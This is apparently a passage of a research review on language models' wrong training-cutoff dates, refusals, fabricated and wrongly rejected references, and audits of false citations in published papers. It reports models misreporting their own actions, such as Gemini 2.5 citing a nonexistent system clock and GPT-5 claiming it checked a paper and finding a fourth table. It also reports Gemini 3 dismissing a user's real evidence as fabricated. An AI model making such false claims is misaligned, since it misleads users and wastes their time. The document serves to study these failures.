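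### Models that misstate their own cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues also recorded the cutoff each model gave for itself. This table compares those answers with the developers' dates and the drops in accuracy. The last column gives the share of questions each model refused after its last drop in accuracy.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops in accuracy | Refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
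| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | none | Jul 2024 | Jul 2024 | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |

When models get their own date wrong, they nearly always give one that is too early. Developers gave a date for 23 of the models in the full list. Of those models, 17 gave an earlier date for themselves, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one.

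gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021 as its cutoff, which was almost three years too early. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its post-training may have made it overly conservative about what it knows. Or it may have learned the date from text about GPT-3.5, an older model that did have that cutoff, since many web pages must have quoted the date after ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b and an unrelated open model, OpenChat 3.5, also gave September 2021.

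A model may state different cutoff dates in different replies. In the replies about coauthors that Kalhor and Mashhadi collected, DeepSeek R1 put its knowledge cutoff in July 2024 in one, dated its latest training data to "2023-10" in another, and described public sources "as of 2023" in a third. July 2024 matches the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured in a version of R1. The model evidently generates its stated cutoff like any other text, so the date is an unreliable guide to which papers it could have been trained on.

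The refusal rates in the table are more encouraging. Models were told to write "I don't know" rather than speculate, and several did so for nearly every question about events after their last drop. So a model can correctly decline to answer questions about events after its cutoff, even if it gives the wrong date for that cutoff. Smaller models did worse, and Gemma 3 4B refused only 13% of these questions. Caution also had a drawback, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of the questions about events before February 2023.

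These questions were about news, and a model may well behave differently when asked about a paper. Even with news, a lack of information could lead a model to make a false claim. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking a model when the boxer George Foreman died. He died in March 2025, but a model whose data ends earlier might reply that he is still alive. They warn that the grader could mark this answer as correct because it sounds reasonable.

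### When Gemini denied that it was 2025

The best-known case of a model denying the current year occurred in November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google results, it called them fabricated and pointed out supposed signs that an AI had made them. Karpathy wrote on X that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

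Karpathy had forgotten to turn on Gemini 3's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model retrieved current headlines, and its reply gave the correct date and included an apology. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the reply: "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

Karpathy attributed the error to the model's pre-training data, which ended in 2024. That explains the wrong year but not why the model dismissed the evidence. The articles, screenshots and search results were all given to the model as input, but only the search results changed its answer. A model could also dismiss the first page of a 2026 paper if someone pasted it in, although Karpathy didn't try this.

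A commenter in the forum discussion *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the behaviour is a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read, often with a false story about the situation. A model trained to reject strange claims in its input might also reject a true claim about the date. This is plausible, but the commenter offered it only as a guess.

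Users had reported similar problems with Gemini 2.5 months earlier. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, one user posted the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. It had noticed dates from 2025 in a file and put them down to a wrongly set clock on the user's computer. When the user wrote that it was 3 April 2025, the reasoning listed four possible explanations:

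- a typo, which it marked as most likely
- a user who really thought it was 2025
- a test of the model
- a wrong clock on the user's computer

The list didn't include the possibility that the user was right. The reply then gave the date as 3 April 2024, "according to my internal system clock and calendar data". The model probably took the day and month from the user's message and changed only the year. The claim about a clock is false, like Mixtral's claim to have searched databases.

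Such an error can waste a lot of time. Another user in the thread complained that when they asked about a technical fault, the chatbot kept attributing it to a wrong date on their system, so they went looking for a problem that didn't exist.

One user in the thread found that Gemini's web app gave the right date, while the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, gave the date as May 2024. Another explained that the web app has tools that can look up the date and that AI Studio has none by default.

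Training cutoffs don't explain every case. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana about events in December 2024. It replied that this date was in the future, although its documentation lists a cutoff of June 2025. Sparse data on the last months before the cutoff or post-training examples with older dates could explain this.

These are all anecdotes. They show that some versions of Gemini denied the year, sometimes against clear evidence, but not how often this happened, because people mostly post replies that surprise them. None involved a question about a paper's authors.

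### Real references that models call false

The closest thing to a measured rate comes from tests of models as reference checkers. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave models reference entries in BibTeX format and asked them to label each one valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The models in this part of the study had no search tool, so they judged each entry from memory.

The real entries came from DBLP, a large computer science bibliography. The main set covered papers from big machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2023. The team then added 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, plus 148 false entries. The table gives the share of real references that each model labeled as hallucinated, excluding those it marked as uncertain.

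| Model | Training cutoff | Papers from 2021–23 | Papers from 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6% | 76.3% |
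| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |

Five of these seven models called real references false far more often when the papers were recent. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose by more than 60 percentage points. A smaller test that included preprints from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The models also caught more of the false entries from the later years, but mainly because they flagged most entries, real or false. GPT-5.1 flagged 95.8% of the false entries and 75.9% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues consider a 2% fabrication rate realistic for a conference, which would mean 20 fabricated references in every 1,000. If GPT-5.1 checked 1,000 recent references with that share of fabrications and flagged them at the same rates, it would flag about 19 fabricated references and 744 real ones, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

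A model with little data about 2025 may invent papers from that year when asked to name some, and reject real ones when asked to check them. In GhostCite, Xu and colleagues had models supply references and found that almost all of those dated 2025 were invalid.

A late cutoff helps less than we might expect. Most of the papers from 2024 must have appeared before Qwen3-235B's training data ended in June 2025, yet the model rejected about four in five recent references. This is further evidence that a model may have learned little about work published shortly before its cutoff. The two Gemini models have the same cutoff but very different rejection rates, which Kim and colleagues attribute to post-training. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was also far better than Flash at recalling references in the biomedical test, so it may simply recall more of the recent papers.

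It isn't clear why the two Claude models are the exceptions. They may have learned that an unfamiliar paper can be real, or they may have recalled these papers from training. Kim and colleagues tested whether models could name a paper's authors from its title, and the results suggested that Opus 4.7 wasn't relying on memory alone. They consider this preliminary because only two models, both from one company, held steady, and only one late-cutoff model from another company came close.

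The exact percentages are only a rough guide. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt changed a model's rate of false flags by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. The companies' services also change over time. With the same prompt and settings, Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of the older real papers in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

A verdict of "hallucinated" can also apply to a real paper cited with the wrong authors or venue, so a model might reject a reference over one detail without denying that the paper exists. A prompt that asks for errors may also make a model reject more references than an ordinary question would. The rates show that many models treat recent papers as suspect, but they probably overstate how often a chatbot would deny in conversation that such a paper exists.

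### Does it help to supply the date?

To handle a recent paper correctly, a model needs both today's date and its training cutoff. With only today's date, it can give the year as 2026 but may still call a paper fake because it has no memory of it, and it may treat the cutoff as the present if that is the only date it has. It also has to apply the rule that having no information about work published after the cutoff doesn't show that the work is fake. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 5 supplies both dates and the rule, but the company hasn't published a test of how much difference they make.

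Users disagree about whether giving the model the date is enough. In *Time craziness from the past* (2025), another thread on Google's forum, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 called a screenshot of their phone's date "hypothetical". Someone suggested adding a sentence with today's date to the system instructions. A third user tried this, but the model still assumed a different date. The user who had suggested it then posted a reply in which Gemini 2.5 stated the date correctly and used it to work out how long an experiment had left to run. The answer was a day short, but this was due to a counting error. The two users may have had different versions or settings, so their reports don't necessarily conflict.

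Kim and colleagues tested a related remedy. In the prompt, they reminded the model that its training data has a cutoff and told it not to guess, but to answer "uncertain" if the reference might be more recent or if it couldn't recall the paper with confidence.

With this note, GPT-5.1 stopped calling real recent papers false when it gave a verdict. But it also answered "uncertain" for 52.7% of the older entries, so much of the improvement came from giving fewer verdicts. Qwen3-235B also became indiscriminately cautious, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

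The note had a more selective effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With it, the model answered "uncertain" for 48.9% of the recent entries but only 8.7% of the older ones, and its rate of false flags on recent papers roughly halved from 18.6%. This is close to the behaviour we want, since the model became cautious mainly about papers it was less likely to have information about.

The note combined several instructions, so we can't tell whether the reminder about the cutoff mattered or whether permission to be uncertain would have been enough. It also omitted today's date and the cutoff date, which models often get wrong. No published test seems to have included today's date in the prompt and counted how many real papers the model treated as nonexistent.

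## Evidence from use: chatbots with search and references in print

Gemini 3 gave the right year once it had search results. Search seems to help with references too, since models that can look up a paper get far more of its details right than models answering from memory. But models with search still make many errors, and the search sometimes returns the wrong material. False references also end up in published papers, and two large audits have estimated how many.

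### Reading a paper through a chatbot

In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in their ordinary web apps with search available. In one task, they gave the model the web addresses of several papers and a claim about each, and asked whether each paper supported its claim. A query failed if even one verdict was wrong or missing. They then repeated the queries with three papers through the API, including the papers' full text in the input.

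| Model | Failed queries, web app with addresses | Failed queries, API with full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 3% |

Each query contains three claims, so the failure rate for a single claim is lower. If errors are independent, GPT-5's 12% means it got about 4% of individual claims wrong. At that rate it should fail about 35% of queries with ten papers, but it failed 72%, so a longer list made it worse at each item.

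The team traced many of the failures to how the apps search. The apps often retrieved several times as many sources as the user had listed, which mixed in conflicting information. The models also tended to start with the abstract and stop reading once they found something relevant. Supplying the full text makes searching unnecessary.

The gap of 11 to 15 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of document access alone, because an app also has its own system prompt and settings. The test also had no closed-book version, so it can't show how much a document improves on answers from memory.

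Performance on another task depended heavily on the set-up. The models had to count a paper's figures and tables and copy out its captions and the last sentence of its introduction. GPT-5 failed on 73% of papers in the web app. When the team ran it through the API in a program that let it use search tools up to ten times, it got 88–92% right, but responses took three to five times as long.

A model with access to a document may still rely on memory. When asked about the conference version of "Attention Is All You Need", GPT-5 replied that it had checked that version and found four tables, but there are only three. The caption it gave for the fourth probably came from another version of the paper. Wu and colleagues noticed that models kept to fixed answers about well-known papers even when the retrieved text contradicted those answers.

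### GPT-5 leaves entries out and Gemini fills them in

The contrast between refusing and fabricating comes from a third task. The team gave each model the titles of three, five or ten computer science papers and asked for BibTeX entries, the plain-text records that reference software reads. They had confirmed that an ordinary search for each title returned the right paper as the top result. They counted a query as a failure if any entry was wrong or missing.

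| Titles in the query | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| 5 | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| 10 | 98% | 78% | 48% |

When GPT-5 failed, it usually returned fewer entries than the user had asked for. Wu and colleagues call this a refusal and report it for 66% of cases. That figure must refer to the queries with ten titles, because GPT-5 failed far less often on the others. Gemini always returned the full number of entries, but in 35% of its replies to queries with ten titles, at least one identifier led to a different paper.

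GPT-5 still gave some of the entries, so an incomplete list isn't the same as declining to answer. The failure rate also counts missing and false entries equally, although a missing entry does less harm. By this measure GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on ten titles, but someone who copies entries without checking them might still be better off with GPT-5.

The team thinks both models were reacting to conflicting search results, for example from code repositories that list a paper's details differently. They suspect that training rewards replies that look complete. That would explain why Gemini fills gaps, much as a required number of names seemed to produce placeholder coauthors. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 leaves gaps. General caution doesn't explain this either, because GPT-5 answered confidently, and often wrongly, when asked for captions and table counts.

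A real search can also mislead if it is too narrow. When asked for papers from August 2023 on a way of watermarking AI-generated text, GPT-5 replied that it had found none matching the keywords. The user then named one, and GPT-5 replied that it fitted well. Unlike Mixtral's invented search, this one probably took place, but finding nothing was poor evidence that no such paper existed.

### BibTeX entries from models that can search

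Rao and Callison-Burch ran a larger test of reference details with search turned on. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for a BibTeX entry for each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The prompt gave the title and first author, or both authors if there were two. The team compared nine fields, such as year, journal and page numbers, with records from several databases, and accepted details from any published version of the paper.

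Across all three models, 83.6% of the fields were correct, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors at all.

| Papers | Fields correct | All authors' surnames correct | Entries with no errors, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 87.4% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 77.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 68.2% | 23–39% |

The models did much better at naming authors here than in the closed-book tests. Most of the rarely cited papers here had only a handful of citations, yet the models got every surname right for 77% of them. In the forced author test, about 98% of the names that models gave for papers with 0–2 citations were invented. Search may not explain the whole difference, because the tests used different models and this prompt supplied the first author. But knowing one author would rarely let a model guess all the others, so search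 must account for much of the difference.

Each model searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so not searching doesn't explain their poor results on these papers. Consulting more sources didn't guarantee a better result. GPT-5 typically consulted about 50 sources per entry and Gemini about 8, but Gemini got 83% of the fields right for recent papers and GPT-5 only 57%.

Most errors were small. Of the fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from some other paper. Only 14 of the 2,793 entries had three or more of the nine fields from a wrong source. These results look much better than the fabrication rates in earlier sections, but the prompts named real papers, so the models did not have to come up with any.

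The team then tested two ways of correcting entries with a tool that fetches records from bibliographic databases. In one, GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while writing an entry. The share of error-free entries rose from 46% to 69% for GPT-5 and from 53% to 70% for Claude, but 4.8% of previously correct fields became wrong.

In the other, a program fetched the record after the model had finished and prompted the model to revise its entry. This raised the share of entries with no errors from 50.9% to 78.3% across all three models, and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the correct fields.

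The second result is probably too optimistic. The program received each paper's web address or DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign, but a user who asks for a reference often has neither. A user who has the DOI could more simply copy the database record without using a model. The team also used the same tool to build part of the answer key, so some of its mistakes may have counted as correct.

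### Links that lead nowhere

Chatbots with search often cite web addresses instead of full references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested whether these addresses work. It counted an address as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of the addresses from ten systems were hallucinated. These figures could be too high, because the archive never saved some real pages.

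Google's "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and then writes a long report, had the worst result. It is based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and hallucinated 13.3% of its web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's deep research agent hallucinated 3.5%, so reports of this length don't have to be this unreliable.

In a further experiment, three models answered 435 questions with a tool that checks whether a web address works. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the addresses, often because the site blocked automated visitors. In a sample of 600 of these, about 11% seemed dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the final rates.

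A small model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Even when a link works, the page may not support the claim.

### ChatGPT-5 and the orthopaedic guidelines

In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), Bernstein, Bol and colleagues used 70 questions, each based on a recommendation from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Five medical students each asked the chatbot all 70 questions in February and March 2026, and it gave 2,736 references in 350 replies. The students compared each reference with its record in PubMed.

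The researchers found that 195 references (7.13%) were fabricated and 1,350 (49.34%) were correct in all seven fields. PubMed numbers were wrong most often (37.28%), followed by titles (30.70%) and page numbers (27.49%). The listed authors were wrong in 16.23% of references. Some titles blended the names of two similar studies. Only 28 of the 350 replies had no errors in their references.

ChatGPT could start a search automatically, so this isn't a closed-book result. The team neither controlled search nor recorded when it ran, and the 2,736 references may therefore include both looked-up references and ones generated without search.

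The errors were unevenly spread across replies. If each reference independently had a 49.34% chance of being fully correct, a typical reply with eight references would be perfect about 0.4% of the time, but the actual figure was 8%. ChatGPT may have searched for only some questions, but some topics may also have been easier, or some students stricter.

The 7.13% is far below the 36.4% of references that GPT-5.2 fabricated in the closed-book biomedical test, but we can't tell how much of the difference is due to search. Bernstein and colleagues also describe an earlier orthopaedic study in which GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, fabricated only 7.9%. The same model fabricated 83.4% in the biomedical test. Either the earlier orthopaedic study also used search, or these questions and this way of grading produce low rates for almost any model.

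The definition of fabrication also differs. Bernstein and colleagues' definition included works that PubMed doesn't index, so a real book or an article in a small journal could count as fabricated. But they may have counted a badly blended title as only a title error, while the whole reference would have counted as fabricated in the biomedical test. A proper comparison would run the same 70 questions with search switched off.

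### Counting false references in published papers

The tests described so far measure what a chatbot gives its user, whereas audits of published papers measure the errors that remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them. Two audits appeared in May 2026, each covering about 2.5 million papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes one as relying on titles and the other on identifiers, an important difference.

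Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references by title. (They are a different team from the Zhao, Tang and Qian who restricted publication years in their prompts.) The papers dated from 2020 to 2025 and came from the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The check had four steps:

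1. Software looked for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that didn't look like academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a title if it had a clear match or if several papers cited it.

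Many references that fail all four steps are still real. They may contain typing errors or come from obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as hallucinated. They measure how many references went unmatched before chatbots became popular and count only the increase since then.

For example, suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.3% in 2025 (these figures are invented). Of a million references from 2025, 13,000 would be unmatched and the estimate would be 3,000 hallucinations, but nobody could tell which of the 13,000 they were.

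| Source | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The headline estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 is a projection. It assumes that the trend up to August continued until December, so it is much less exact than it looks.

Subtracting the earlier rate corrects for ordinary false positives only if they stay equally common. If authors began citing more very new preprints or more obscure sources after 2022, or if indexes fell behind, chatbots would not have caused all of the increase.

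Other features of the method make the estimate too low. A real title with invented authors counts as a match, although wrong coauthors are among models' most common errors. The last step can also accept a false title if several papers have copied it. This is a risk because Zhao and colleagues report a growing number of works that exist in Google Scholar only as citations.

Many papers contain a few false references, but only a small number have reference lists that are mostly invented. This suggests that authors usually mix a chatbot's suggestions with real references and don't check them all. Existing safeguards miss most of the false ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. Of the nonexistent references found in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% remained in the published version.

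### The stricter audit in *The Lancet*

Topaz and colleagues, who also ran the 26-model experiment, published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the audit covered 2,471,758 papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, but the team checked only the 97.1 million with a PubMed number.

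CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* explains that software looked up each reference by its identifying number and compared the record with the details given in the paper. If the two didn't match, the reference went through several filters meant to remove false alarms, then searches of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference that appeared in none of these searches counted as fabricated. A real work cited with the wrong number counted as a reference error.

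The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives 4,406, probably because two digits were swapped.) The share of papers with at least one rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

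About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers, which is worrying because doctors often rely on reviews to summarise a field.

Topaz and colleagues tested their method on 500 records. According to Practical Neurology, this let them estimate how many flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that their letter left out considerable detail about its methods. Without that detail, outsiders can't easily judge how many false positives remain.

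The audit probably misses far more fabricated references than it wrongly includes real ones. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so many fabricated references must be among the 28.5 million that the team didn't check. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article suggests that some fabricated references have numbers only because a publisher's software attached the closest match.

The same commenter searched reference lists for entries naming both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. One, in a materials science journal outside the audit, seemed to contain nine fabricated references. If that is right, the placeholder names in chatbots' replies reach print without the warning that they are invented. But nobody seems to have checked the commenter's list independently.

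Even for PubMed Central, the two audits' estimates differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so this is roughly 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 27 per 10,000 references for August 2025.

The two audits' methods could explain much of this gap. One team counted only references that have a PubMed number and fail every check, while the other counted any increase in titles that can't be found. The true rate is probably in between. Both teams found that the number rose sharply from 2024. This rise matters more than either total because each team applied the same method to every year.

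### What a printed reference can't reveal

An audit can show that a reference is false, but not how it was produced. There is good indirect evidence that language models produced many false references. Zhao and colleagues found more of them in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, and in fields where such writing was more common. They also found that researchers credited in the false references had published 68.8% more papers than those credited in comparable real references, which fits the tendency of models to recall famous people and papers. But a false reference doesn't show whether the person who cited it used GPT-4o, Claude or some other model. Topaz and colleagues also list paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes.

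We also can't tell whether the chatbot had search. Zhao and colleagues point out that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that AI search and research agents may have contributed. This is possible, but the delay could also have a simpler explanation, since people adopted chatbots gradually and papers often appear many months after their authors write them.

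The rise in print doesn't show that models are getting worse. More authors may simply be asking them for references, and the number that reaches print also depends on how often models decline and how carefully authors check:

false references in print = requests × share answered × share of answers fabricated × share that nobody catches

Suppose authors ask chatbots for a reference 10,000 times and catch 90% of the false ones before publication. If the model declines half the requests and fabricates 20% of its answers, 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 100 false references would reach print. A model that never declines and fabricates 10% of its answers would also lead to 100. An audit of published papers would find the same number of false references for both models, because refusals don't appear in reference lists. Only records of the conversations could show how often chatbots declined.
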